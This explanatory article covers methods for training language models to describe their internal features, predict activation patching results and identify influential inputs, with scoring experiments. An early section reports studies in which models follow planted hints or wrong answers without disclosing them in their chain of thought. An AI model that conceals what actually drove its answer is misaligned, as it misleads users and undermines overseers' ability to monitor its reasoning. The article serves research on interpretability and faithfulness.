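# Training language models to explain features, activation interventions and token influence from the results of interpretability tools

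## The three questions and the tools that answer them

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). It learns to do this by training on large amounts of text, but its developers don't know in detail what procedure it has learned. Interpretability researchers study this procedure by examining the inside of the model. They have built different tools to answer three questions: what a pattern of numbers inside the model represents, how changing that pattern changes the output, and which part of the input influenced an answer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) proposed training a language model on the results of these tools, so that a user could ask a new question of the same kind in plain English and get an answer without running the tool.

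Without this training, it would be simpler to just ask a model to explain its answer, but the explanation can be wrong. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives a small example. When asked how it got 95 from 36 + 59, Anthropic's model Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The researchers traced the computation and found that one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another, in parallel, worked out the last digit. Anthropic suggests that a model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but has to develop its own way of doing it.

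Experiments with planted hints give an idea of how often this happens. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, they checked whether the model mentioned it in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with openly available weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, but Young does not claim that the model has become more likely to mention hints, because his hints were more explicit, his judging was more lenient, and the model behind the interface may have changed. On the same 10,276 cases, one of his classifiers found an acknowledgement in 69.7% and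 the other in 82.6%, so rates from different studies are hardly comparable.

Newer models still make these omissions. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) placed a wrong answer in a tag next to graduate-level science questions that the models could otherwise solve. All eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, chose the planted answer more often than they did with no hint, and often did not disclose it. The rate of concealed hint-following exceeded the no-hint baseline by 3 percentage points in the least affected models and by 38 in GPT-5.5. Models disclose less conspicuous cues even less often. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences. Every model recorded its decision to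 tailor the answer less often when the information came through a software tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it. Models also leave out influences that no one planted. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) uses the term "unverbalized biases" for factors that systematically sway a model's decisions without ever appearing as a justification, such as demographic cues in hiring.

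Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the usual reading of these tests. They argue that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any short text has to compress a computation spread over a whole network. Their results partly support this. When they drew 16 explanations from the small model Gemma-3-4B instead of one, the chance that at least one mentioned a professor's suggested answer was close to 90%, but the extra samples barely helped when the hints were in metadata. Whether an explanation is incomplete or unfaithful affects what one concludes about the model, but in either case a person who reads only that explanation misses the decisive fact.

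In all the hint experiments, the researchers expose the omission without relying on the explanation. They run the question with and without the hint and see whether the answer changes. This comparison is itself an interpretability tool, the simplest of the three that Li and colleagues use. The other two require looking at what happens between input and output.

### Activations and the residual stream

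Take the sentence "Paris is the capital of", and suppose that each word is one token, which gives five token positions. The model begins by replacing each token with a vector, a list of numbers known as its embedding. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a second block (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) that works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

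*h*(ℓ, t) = *h*(ℓ − 1, t) + attention output + MLP output

Here ℓ is the layer and t is the token position. The running sum at one position is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer, *h*(ℓ, t), is an activation. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the activation at "of" after the last layer, and "France" should have the highest probability.

Llama-3.1-8B, a model with openly available weights that Li and colleagues used for much of their work, has 32 layers, and each activation is a vector of 4,096 numbers. The five-word sentence therefore produces 160 activations, or about 655,000 unlabeled numbers.

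### Features and automatic labels

A single component of a network often responds to several unrelated things, so looking at the numbers in an activation one at a time is of limited use. A more useful unit is a direction, which is a vector *v* of the same length as the activation. The activity of *v* at a token is the inner product of *v* with the activation there. If *v* has high activity on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" and almost none on "is" or "the", then it is a plausible feature, meaning a direction that stands for one recognisable property (here, being the name of a city).

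A sparse autoencoder finds such directions without anyone having to guess the property beforehand. It is a small network that approximates an activation as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, *h* ≈ *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + …, with nearly all the weights *f* at zero. It is trained to match the original activation closely while using few non-zero weights, which tends to produce directions that a person can understand. The public collection of dictionaries that Li and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,000 features for each layer, or more than four million for the whole model.

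The autoencoder supplies only the direction, and the name has to come from elsewhere. A researcher collects passages on which the feature is active, shows them to a language model with the activity marked, and has it write a short description such as "city names". To score this automatic label, another language model, the simulator, receives the description and a passage and guesses how active the feature is on each token. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activity. "City names" would lead the simulator to expect activity on "Paris" in the example sentence and nowhere else. "Proper nouns" would also lead it to expect activity on "Smith", and the score would suffer. With several candidate descriptions *E*, one keeps the best:

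*E*\* = argmax over *E* of the average, across texts *x*, of corr(real activity on *x*, activity predicted from *E*)

This method shows what kind of text a direction is active on, but not whether the model uses the direction. The label can also be wrong. Li and colleagues describe a feature that is active on phrases like "rather than" and "not", which the public website Neuronpedia labels as being about technical terms in computing. Somebody has to train the autoencoder once for each layer, and every feature then needs its own search through text and its own calls to the language models that write and score descriptions. Anyone can look up a finished label on Neuronpedia, but to make a new one, a researcher needs the model's activations, and so in practice its weights.

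### Activation patching

To find out whether an activation matters for an answer, researchers interfere with it. They first run the model on "Rome is the capital of" and save the activation at one layer and one position, say at "Rome". Then they run it on "Paris is the capital of", and when the computation reaches the same layer and position they overwrite the activation there with the saved one. Everything downstream continues from the altered value. Li and colleagues write the operation as

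M(*x*; *h*(ℓ, t)(*x*) ← *h*(ℓ, t)(*x′*))

where M is the model, *x* the Paris sentence and *x′* the Rome sentence. If the output switches from "France" to "Italy", the activation at that spot carried the information that decides between the two countries.

The effect of overwriting a vector is predictable at both ends of the network. Before the first layer, the vector at "Paris" depends on that word alone, so overwriting it has the same effect as typing "Rome" instead. After the last layer, the prediction depends only on the vector at "of", so overwriting the vector at "Paris" there changes nothing, while overwriting the one at "of" gives exactly the output for the Rome sentence. The information about the city moves from one position to the other somewhere in between, and researchers can find where by patching one layer at a time.

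If patching an activation changes the output, that is causal evidence, which a label alone never provides. But it covers only one pair of sentences and one place in the network. An unchanged output is weaker evidence, because another activation may carry the same information. Patching takes one run of the model for each place patched, plus two ordinary runs, so a complete map of the five-word example takes 160 patched runs, and a new pair of sentences means starting again. Explaining a single computation more fully takes far more work. Anthropic says its method takes a few hours of human effort for prompts of only tens of words, and even then captures only a fraction of the total computation. All this work requires someone who can program and who has the access to read and overwrite activations while the model runs. Ordinary customers of a commercial model don't have that access.

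### Input ablation

The remaining tool uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Suppose a multiple-choice question about the first US president lists Washington as A and Adams as B, and ends with the line "Hint: B". The researcher runs the model on the whole text *x*, deletes the part of interest *x̃* (here the hint), runs the model again, and compares M(*x*) with M(*x* \ *x̃*). If the model answers B with the hint and A without it, the hint changed the answer. If it answers B both times, the hint made no difference to the choice, whatever the model wrote about it.

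A model that samples its words at random can give different answers to the same text, so a difference between the two runs may be due to chance. To avoid this, Young set the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero, and Li and colleagues compare the single most likely next token. The comparison can also miss an influence if the text contains two hints that both point to B. Deleting either one may not change the answer, and a researcher who tests them one at a time may wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

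Testing one deletion takes two runs. Testing ten sentences one at a time takes eleven runs, including one on the full text, and testing every combination of them takes 1,024. Young's experiment needed 41,832 runs. Of these, 5,976 were on the plain questions, which he could reuse for every kind of hint, and 35,856 were on questions with hints. He ran them all through a commercial interface without using the weights, so anyone who can send text to a model can do the same, at least if they know which part of the text to suspect.

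### The tools' results as training data

Each of these procedures ends in something that one can write down as a question and an answer.

| Tool | Question | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic labelling | What kinds of text activate this direction? | City names |
| Activation patching | If this activation replaces the one at "Paris", does the output change, and to what? | It changes to "Italy" |
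| Input ablation | If one removes "Hint: B", does the answer change, and to what? | It changes to A |

The proposal is to run the tools many times on one language model, the target model, and use the resulting question-answer pairs to train an explainer model to produce the answer from the question. The explainer can start as a copy of the target or be a different model. When a question contains a direction or an activation, the explainer receives the vector itself in its prompt, in place of a word's embedding.

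This approach is appealing largely because it saves compute and gives more people access. The compute-heavy runs happen once, to build the training set, and afterwards answering a question takes about as much compute as answering any other short question to a language model. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Li (2024; the essay has that date but discusses papers from late 2025) complains that the field's tools have grown more powerful while remaining invisible to ordinary users. In her example, a model diagnoses acid reflux, and a doctor who wants to know what the diagnosis was based on should be able to ask in the same conversation and get an answer that reflects the model's computation.

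When a trained explainer answers "Italy", it predicts what someone would observe by patching the activation, a measurement that perhaps nobody has carried out. The explainer can be wrong where the tool would have been right. It can also learn the tool's own mistakes, such as the mislabelled "rather than" feature, because the training data present them as correct answers. Li concedes this, and describes trained explainers as giving up some faithfulness in return for scale.

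### From neuron labels to trained explainers

The idea grew out of the automatic labelling of neurons, the individual units of a network. Earlier labelling methods for image networks chose from a fixed list of concepts. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, trained a model to write free descriptions instead. They took about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models, collected the 15 images that most activated each neuron, and asked three people to describe what the active regions had in common. They trained a captioning model on these 60,000 descriptions, and it could describe neurons in networks it had not seen, with labels as specific as "splashes of water". So a model trained to explain another network already existed in 2022, but it worked from images, and people had written its training answers.

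Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied the approach to text and used GPT-4 instead of people to write the explanations. They gave the model sequences of tokens with a neuron's activity on each token and asked for a short account of what the neuron responds to, according to Atkinson and Feucht (2024) in *Automated Interpretability*. The work also introduced scoring by simulation. In an announcement with the same title as the paper, OpenAI released explanations and scores for every neuron in the older model GPT-2 and called the explanations "imperfect". GPT-4 had no special training for the task and received only text and activity values, not the vectors inside GPT-2.

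By 2024 other researchers had begun to insert activations directly into a language model's prompt, at first with no training and then with training on questions about the text the activations came from. Li and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce and at MIT, posted their paper in November 2025 and revised it in February 2026. One of them, Jacob Andreas of MIT, also co-wrote the 2022 paper on vision models. The group took its training answers from interpretability procedures instead, and these answers covered the outcomes of interventions as well as the meaning of features.

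## Feeding a vector to a language model and training it to answer

Once the tools have produced question-answer pairs, the rest is ordinary supervised training. Li and colleagues describe every tool as a procedure *T* that takes a target model M and a question *q* and returns an explanation *E*. The explainer model receives only the question, and training adjusts it to give the recorded explanation a high probability. The quantity to minimise is

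*L* = −average over *q* of log *p*(*E* = *T*(M, *q*) | *q*)

where *p* is the explainer's probability. This is the cross-entropy loss, which language models also minimise when they first learn to predict text. A model writes one token at a time, so the loss for an explanation is a sum over its tokens. Suppose the recorded answer is "city names". If the explainer gives "city" a probability of 0.5 and then gives "names" 0.8, its loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.8, or about 0.92. Certainty about both words would bring the loss to zero. The loss depends on the exact wording, so an explainer that favours "names of towns" gets a high loss even though the description is nearly as good.

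Training changes the explainer and leaves the target model fixed. Li and colleagues either update all of the explainer's weights or use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weight matrices and trains small additional ones alongside them.

An explainer that starts as a copy of the target has different weights after the first training step. It would then answer some questions differently, and its explanations describe the model it was copied from. Li and colleagues concede that this is not strictly self-explanation, but they consider it more useful to explain an existing pretrained model than to require a changing model to stay consistent with itself.

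### Inserting a vector into the prompt

A question about deleting a hint is plain text, but a question about a feature or an activation contains a vector, and a vector has no spelling. Li and colleagues get it into the explainer's prompt as follows:

1. They write a question such as "What does X mean at layer 19?", where X is a placeholder between two marker tokens.
2. The explainer looks up the embedding of every token, as it would for any text.
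3. They replace the embedding of the placeholder with the vector *v*.
4. The explainer runs as usual from the first layer on and writes its answer.

This is possible because the embedding is the first value of the residual stream, so an activation from layer 19 has the same length as an embedding and can take its place. Li and colleagues also tried features from outside the target's residual stream, but the explainers reproduced those explanations poorly. The researchers suspect that a vector has to go into the same type of location it came from.

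If the explainer and the target are different models, their vectors may differ in length. Vectors in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 numbers, while those in Llama-3.1-70B have 8,192. Li and colleagues therefore multiply the target's vector *v* by a matrix Π(ℓ) and insert Π(ℓ)*v* into the explainer. They train a separate matrix for each layer ℓ of the target, together with the explainer. When the 70B model explains the 8B model, each matrix has 8,192 × 4,096 entries, or about 34 million.

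The matrix can start out random, or the researchers can first fit it on web text so that the target's projected activation comes as close as possible to the explainer's own activation on the same text. This choice greatly affects comparisons between explainers. Qwen3-8B also gets a projection, even though its vectors have 4,096 numbers like those of Llama-3.1-8B, because there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to use the same direction for the same property.

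### Asking an untrained model

A language model can summarise a passage on request, so in *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) put an activation where the passage would be. Their prompt for LLaMA-2-70B-Chat contains a placeholder five times, followed by the start of a reply, "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". At layer 3 they overwrite the values at the placeholders with the activation, and the unmodified model completes the reply.

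One difficulty is that a model, once it has begun a sentence, continues it with whatever usually follows. If the reply is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have contained only "Mount Everest". Chen and colleagues therefore give each token of the reply a relevancy score:

P(token | prompt, earlier tokens, activation) − P(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

After "a popular tourist", the word "attraction" is likely with or without the activation, so it scores low. A test of the whole method used descriptions of text-based game worlds. The model received an activation from an object's name and chose which of two possible states of the object was true. It chose correctly in roughly 60% to 80% of cases, compared with about half for guessing, and did better with activations from later layers. A linear probe, a simple classifier on the activations, needed about 100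 training examples to do as well.

At about the same time, *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) described a more general version. The researcher chooses the prompt, the position and layer at which the vector goes in, the model that receives it, and a function that transforms it on the way. Many older tools are special cases of this method. The receiving model can also be larger than the one under study, such as Vicuna 13B for activations from Vicuna 7B. In one example, the model described activations taken from successive layers at the last token of "Alexander the Great". The descriptions referred first to Great Britain, then to the Great Depression, and only at later layers to Alexander. In 12 tests of whether an activation reveals a particular fact, the untrained method beat trained probes in six and was comparable in five.

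They also point out a limit that applies to trained explainers as well. If someone inserts the activation for "France" into the prompt "The capital of X is" and the model answers "Paris", the activation may still contain nothing about the capital, because the layers after the insertion can supply that knowledge.

The main practical problem is sensitivity to scale. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) multiplied feature directions from Gemma 2B by different numbers before inserting them. When the vector was too small, the model gave contradictory explanations. When it was too large, the explanations became generic, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". The best scale differed between features. The text is fluent at every scale, so a reader who sees only one explanation can't tell whether the scale was right.

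Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to choose the scale automatically from measurements inside the model. Their best rule combines the similarity between the feature and a later activation with the model's uncertainty about its first word. It often puts the right scale among its top three but doesn't reliably pick the best one. They then examined 100 features for which the self-explanation disagreed with an existing automatic label. On a lenient reading, only the self-explanation was right for 33 features and only the label for 9. On a strict reading, the counts were 20 and 21. So the untrained method can compete with these labels, which GPT-3.5 had written from only a few examples, but only if someone reads the output at several scales. It also tends to describe a word's meaning when the feature responds to its spelling. For a feature active on words that begin with "Char", it produced explanations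 that fit "charity" and "charming".

### Training only the adapter

In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) address this fault without changing the language model at all. They freeze its weights and train only an adapter, a small function that transforms the vector before it enters the prompt:

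*f*(*h*) = α*h* + *b*

Here α is a single number and the bias vector *b* has the same length as *h*, which gives 4,097 trainable parameters for Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt asks what a placeholder means, *f*(*h*) replaces the placeholder's embedding, and training minimises the same cross-entropy on the recorded label. The model's weights never change, so the model that writes the explanation is the same as the one being explained, whereas a fine-tuned copy would differ from it.

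The training data come from sparse autoencoder directions, paired with their automatic labels, and from 49,637 Wikipedia topics. For each topic, Pepper and colleagues took the activation at the end of a prompt like "Tell me about factorials", subtracted the average activation over all topics, and paired the result with up to 20 descriptions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote.

They compared several adapters on autoencoder features from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. All vectors had length 1 at the start, and the table gives the loss on features outside the training set.

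| Adapter | Trained numbers | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, *h* | 0 | 4.834 |
| Scale only, α*h* | 1 | 4.543 |
| Scale and bias, α*h* + *b* | 4,097 | 1.787 |
| Scale, bias and a low-rank term (rank 64) | 528,000 | 1.619 |
| Full matrix and bias, *Wh* + *b* | 16.8 million | 1.743 |

These losses are averages per label token. If they use natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 4.834 means the model typically gave each correct token a probability of 0.8%, and a loss of 1.787 means 17%. A single learned scale barely helps, which fits the finding that different vectors need different scales. Adding the bias lowers the loss by another 2.76, about 85% of the total gain from the identity to the best adapter.

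The bias matters surprisingly much, given that it is the same for every feature and so can't contain anything about a particular one. Pepper and colleagues tested its effect by inserting a zero vector, which leaves only *b*. An adapter trained on one set of autoencoder labels then produced "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives", and one trained on Wikipedia topics produced "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin". The bias evidently encodes what a typical label in the training data looks like.

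Another experiment separated style from content by training an adapter on labels in capital letters and then varying the scale of the vector. At scale 0.5, where the bias dominates, every output was in capitals but few were accurate. At intermediate scales, the outputs were mostly in capitals and described the right feature about as well as those of a normal adapter. At scale 5.5, only 1.4% were in capitals, and accuracy was lower than at intermediate scales. A good part of the fall in validation loss therefore comes from matching the style of the labels, so the 85% is a poor measure of how much the bias contributes to skill at interpretation.

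The low-rank term *UV*ᵀ*h* adds a limited ability to treat directions differently. *U* and *V* are narrow matrices with 64 columns. A full matrix *W* can transform every direction in its own way, but it overfits on the autoencoder features. Its training loss fell to 0.64 while its validation loss stayed at 1.743, so it had largely memorised the training labels. On the Wikipedia topics, the full matrix was the best adapter, with a loss of 1.160 against 1.366 for scale and bias. Over 90% of the variation among the topic vectors lies in about 200 dimensions, whereas the autoencoder features spread over nearly all 4,096, which leaves much more room for memorising. Pepper and colleagues found that the number of labels per vector did not explain the difference, since the full matrix still did not overfit with one label per topic and still overfit with six labels per feature.

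Training an adapter takes little compute. It took 4 to 6 hours on one A100 graphics processor for the models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and 9 to 15 hours on three A100s for the largest. One adapter trained on features from all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better than 32 adapters each trained on a single layer.

### Scoring the descriptions

Low loss on label tokens doesn't guarantee a true description, since the labels can be wrong. Pepper and colleagues therefore used two tests that compare a description with the feature itself. EleutherAI, a research group, had described both in *Open Source Automated Interpretability for Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024).

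In detection scoring, a judge model reads a feature's description and a set of passages, only some of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. Comparing its predictions with the feature's real activity gives an F1 score, which combines the share of activating passages the judge picked with the share of its picks that were right. A perfect score is 1. The method's weakness is that it samples the inactive passages at random. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A random passage rarely contains "stop", so the description "the word stop" can score well even though it is too broad.

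In generation scoring, a model writes new texts that fit the description, and the researchers check whether the feature is active on them. The hit rate is the share of texts on which the feature's activity is above zero. The description "the word stop" scores lower on this test because many sentences with "stop" contain neither "don't" nor "won't". The test can miss descriptions that are too narrow. If the description mentions only "don't", every text written from it may activate the feature, so the test doesn't reveal that "won't" is missing.

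Wikipedia topics have no autoencoder feature to check, so Pepper and colleagues use retrieval. They turn the generated description into a vector with a separate text-embedding model and find the closest match among roughly 50,000 topics. Recall@1 is the share of cases in which that match is the correct topic.

The largest model whose autoencoder features they tested was Llama-3.3-70B, at layer 50. Every method supplied six candidate descriptions for each feature. For the adapters and untrained SelfIE, these came from six scales.

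| Source of the description | Generation hit rate | Detection F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter with low-rank term | 69.7% | 0.747 |
| Adapter with scale and bias | 66.8% | 0.760 |
| Training label and five paraphrases | 60.4% | 0.701 |
| Training label, six copies | 50.0% | 0.673 |
| Untrained SelfIE | 48.1% | 0.538 |

In the main comparison, the adapter scored 69.7%, against 50.0% for the labels it was trained on. A model can outperform its training labels if their errors are mostly random, just as a line fitted through noisy points can be closer to the truth than the points are. But this comparison favors the adapter, because there were six different adapter outputs to choose from and only six copies of one label. When the copies were replaced with paraphrases, the adapter's advantage was 9.3 points.

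Pepper and colleagues scored all six candidate descriptions once, kept the best, and scored it again with fresh random samples so that a lucky first score wouldn't inflate the result. They did this separately for the detection and generation tests, which often favoured different descriptions of the same feature, so the two columns of scores don't come from a single set of descriptions. For one feature, "Technical and historical explanations of software and technology" scored 0.86 on detection and 0 on generation, while "Windows operating system release history and timeline" scored 0 on detection and 100% on generation. Getting the reported quality for a new vector also requires a way to pick the best of six descriptions, which in these tests meant running the target model and its autoencoder.

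For one feature, the adapter produced much better descriptions than the training label. The label was "The assistant should complete a code snippet", which 51 features share, and texts written from it activated the feature 2% of the time. Untrained SelfIE described the feature at three scales as "a small hill or mound of earth", a kind of alarm and a formal meeting, and texts written from these descriptions activated it 0%, 17% and 3% of the time. With the adapter, the model wrote "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", which scored 100%, and its descriptions at the other two scales scored 98% and 100%. Pepper and colleagues say they picked this example for effect. In one set of 4,541 test features from the 8B model, they counted 30 where every version of the training label scored zero and an adapter's description scored ten out of ten.

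The gain over the labels is smaller on smaller models. For one set of features in Llama-3.1-8B, the best adapter had a hit rate of 59.2%, compared with 56.1% for the paraphrased labels. For the other set, the hit rates were 47.6% and 41.1%, but on detection the best adapter only tied with the original labels at 0.722. In Gemma-2-9B, the adapter reached 38.9% and the paraphrased labels 39.1%, so the adapter improved on untrained SelfIE (28.5%) but not on the labels.

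The improvement looks larger for topics. Without any choice among candidates, the full-matrix adapter had a recall@1 of 82.9%, compared with 0.04% for untrained SelfIE. Recall rises to 93.7% when the researchers pick the best of six attempts, but they do this by comparing each attempt with the correct topic, which a user would not know. The adapter does more than copy words from the prompt. For a prompt about propagating gradients back through a neural network, all five descriptions were about backpropagation or automatic differentiation in neural networks.

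Pepper and colleagues also tested whether larger models interpret their own vectors better, using four Qwen-2.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. As a reference, each model described the topics directly without naming them. Averaged over the middle layers, retrieval from the adapter's descriptions stayed below this reference at every size, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. At the best single layer, however, the 32B model had a lower recall@1 (32.3%) than the 14B model (39.9%).

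### Other data and other training methods

An adapter is more useful if it works on vectors unlike those in its training set. In Llama-3.1-8B, simple adapters did this to some extent. The scale-and-bias adapter trained on Wikipedia topics had hit rates of 39.3% and 47.0% on the two sets of autoencoder features, compared with 30.1% and 36.4% for untrained SelfIE. The full-matrix adapter, which had been the best on topics, did worse than untrained SelfIE, with hit rates of 22.1% and 32.0%. Scale-and-bias adapters trained on features identified 8% to 9% of the topics, compared with 79.4% for one trained on topics.

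The result did not hold in Gemma-2-9B. All three adapters trained on Wikipedia topics had lower hit rates on autoencoder features (16.5% to 26.1%) than untrained SelfIE (28.5%). Training fewer parameters may reduce overfitting, but that alone doesn't produce an adapter that works on every vector.

Pepper and colleagues also compared the adapter with fine-tuning the model on the same data. They used LoRA with rank 4, following the recipe for Activation Oracles, which are explainers trained on other signals. LoRA identified 81.6% of the topics and the adapter 82.9%. On autoencoder features, LoRA had a hit rate of 62.3% and the adapter 59.2%. So for describing a vector, the adapter achieves most of what this small amount of fine-tuning does, without changing the model's weights.

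This comparison covers only the question of what a vector means. Li and colleagues' explainers also have to read a sentence and predict how an intervention would change the output. Pepper and colleagues suggest training adapters on more varied questions but have not done so. They see the adapter's small size as an advantage, because a scale and a bias can't learn a separate trick for each kind of input, while a fine-tuned model has millions of parameters it could use to do that. But the zero-vector experiment shows that even an adapter this small is enough to make the model write a specific and plausible description when the input vector is all zeros.

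### Looking for an unspoken step

The most ambitious test uses ordinary activations, which mix many properties, instead of vectors that each represent one feature or topic. Given "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers "Athens". A person would first identify the author as Plato, whom neither the prompt nor the answer mentions. Pepper and colleagues tested whether the model's activations reveal this intermediate step.

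They started from a public collection of two-step questions and kept the 5,546 for which the model could give the answer without writing out any reasoning and could name the intermediate step when asked. They drew 500 of these. For each question, they took the activations at 20 token positions in all 32 layers and generated ten descriptions of each activation, or 6,400 descriptions per question. They counted a description as a hit if it contained any name for the intermediate person or thing.

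The adapter trained on Wikipedia topics produced at least one description containing the right name for 455 of the 500 questions (91.0%), compared with 282 (56.4%) for untrained SelfIE. This is a lenient test, because each method had 6,400 attempts per question. On the 280 questions where both methods succeeded, 4.26% of the adapter's descriptions contained the right name (about 270 per question), compared with 0.38% (about 24) without training. Training made a large difference, but even on these questions, a description of a randomly chosen activation would usually not contain the right name, and a reader could not tell from the text which descriptions to believe.

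Neither the paper nor its appendices report a false-positive control, such as searching the same descriptions for the intermediate step of a different question. This matters because there are so many attempts. If a wrong name appeared by chance in one out of 10,000 descriptions, 6,400 independent attempts would produce it at least once for about 47% of questions. Chance matches are a real risk with this adapter because it tends to name specific people and works even when the vector contains nothing. Chance is very unlikely to produce 270 hits on one question, so the higher hit rates are good evidence that the names are related to the activations. The 91% figure can't be treated as the same kind of evidence without knowing how many questions had only a few hits.

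Ghandeharioun and colleagues raised a second problem. The activation at "Republic" may represent only the book, and the later layers can add that it is a dialogue by Plato when the model describes the activation. This would count as finding the intermediate step even if the model never represented Plato before answering "Athens". Pepper and colleagues compared the adapter with linear probes, which can't draw on the later layers. At their best layer, the probes found the intermediate step in 67.0% of cases and the adapter in 73.0%, so much of the information seems to be accessible in the activations themselves. But a probe can also learn to associate a book with its author. To show that the model used Plato to reach "Athens", one would have to replace the relevant activation with one that represents a different author and see whether the city changes.

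## Describing what a feature encodes

Most of the experiments by Li and colleagues concern features. Their explainer receives a direction *v* and a layer number, and must describe the kind of text on which *v* is active. These descriptions are hard to grade because "city names", "names of towns" and "places people travel to" could all be fair descriptions of the same feature, whereas a program can check the answer to a patching question, such as "Italy". The results therefore depend a good deal on how the researchers score descriptions.

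### Scoring by simulation

The simulator score is the Pearson correlation between a feature's real activity on each token and the activity the simulator predicts from the description. The labelling procedure keeps the description with the highest average score. The following example uses made-up numbers to compare two candidate descriptions on the text "Smith flew to Tokyo yesterday".

| Token | Real activity | Guess from "city names" | Guess from "proper nouns" |
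|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| flew | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| to | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tokyo | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| yesterday | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The real activity averages 2, so its deviations from the average are −2, −1, −2, 6 and −1. The guesses from "city names" also average 2 and deviate by −2, −2, −2, 8 and −2. Multiplying the two sets of deviations token by token and adding the products gives 60. The squared deviations add up to 46 for the real activity and 80 for the guesses, so the correlation is 60 / √(46 × 80), or 0.99. The same calculation for "proper nouns" gives 40 / √(46 × 120), or 0.54.

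Correlation ignores scale, so a guess of 5 for "Tokyo" would have done as well as 10. The choice of text matters much more. Without "Smith" in the sentence, the two descriptions would lead to the same guesses and get the same score. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's original scoring used ten excerpts, five with the strongest activity and five drawn at random. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it, so the explanation would almost always get a perfect score despite being wrong about half of what it covers.

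Li and colleagues trained their simulator on passages of web text and labels from Neuronpedia. They also used existing Neuronpedia labels as the explainer's training answers, instead of searching for the highest-scoring description of each feature. These labels may therefore not be the best descriptions of their features, so the explainer could improve on them.

### Results on held-out features

The target model was Llama-3.1-8B, and the directions came from Llama Scope, its public set of sparse autoencoder dictionaries. Neuronpedia had feature labels for every layer except layer 3. Li and colleagues set aside 50 features from each of the other 31 layers, 1,550 in all, and trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on other features from the same dictionaries.

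Because each of these features has a reference label, Li and colleagues could also use a simpler measure. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, compares the explainer's description with the label and rates the match from 1 to 5, and they convert this rating to a judge score from 0 to 1. In the examples in the judge's instructions, "Mentions of jazz musicians and concerts" gets a 4 (0.75) against the label "references to music", and "Mentions of dogs and cats" gets a 2 (0.25) against "references to farm animals". They also instruct the judge to choose 5 when a match could be rated either 4 or 5.

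Li and colleagues use two baselines. The first, nearest neighbour, returns the label of the training feature whose direction has the largest inner product with the new one. The second, SelfIE, inserts the vector into an unmodified model. They keep the best of five SelfIE attempts at different strengths, so its scores are an upper bound on what a user would see. All scores in the table are multiplied by 100.

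| Source of the description | Judge score | Simulator score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained explainer | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Reference label | – | 43.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Untrained SelfIE, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 |

The explainer beats the nearest-neighbour method, which looks up the most similar direction, by 17.7 points on the judge score and 11.4 on the simulator score. It must therefore have learned something about how directions relate to meanings.

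The trained explainer's lead over SelfIE depends heavily on the measure. Its judge score is almost twice as high, but its simulator score is only about a quarter higher. The two baselines also rank in a different order on each measure. This is probably because the judge compares the wording of a description with the wording of a label. An explainer trained on many Neuronpedia labels can match how specific they usually are and how they tend to begin. The nearest-neighbour baseline has the same advantage because it returns real labels, but SelfIE does not. Pepper and colleagues found something similar when a vector that was the same for every feature greatly lowered their adapters' loss. The simulator score is less affected by this problem but may not avoid it entirely, because the simulator also learned from Neuronpedia labels and might do better with descriptions in that style.

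The simulator scores are low in absolute terms. On a single text, a correlation of 0.45 would mean the simulator's guesses account for about a fifth of the variation in the feature's activity. The reference labels score no higher, so the problem isn't specific to the explainer. Either short descriptions leave out most of what a typical feature does, or many of these features have no simple description.

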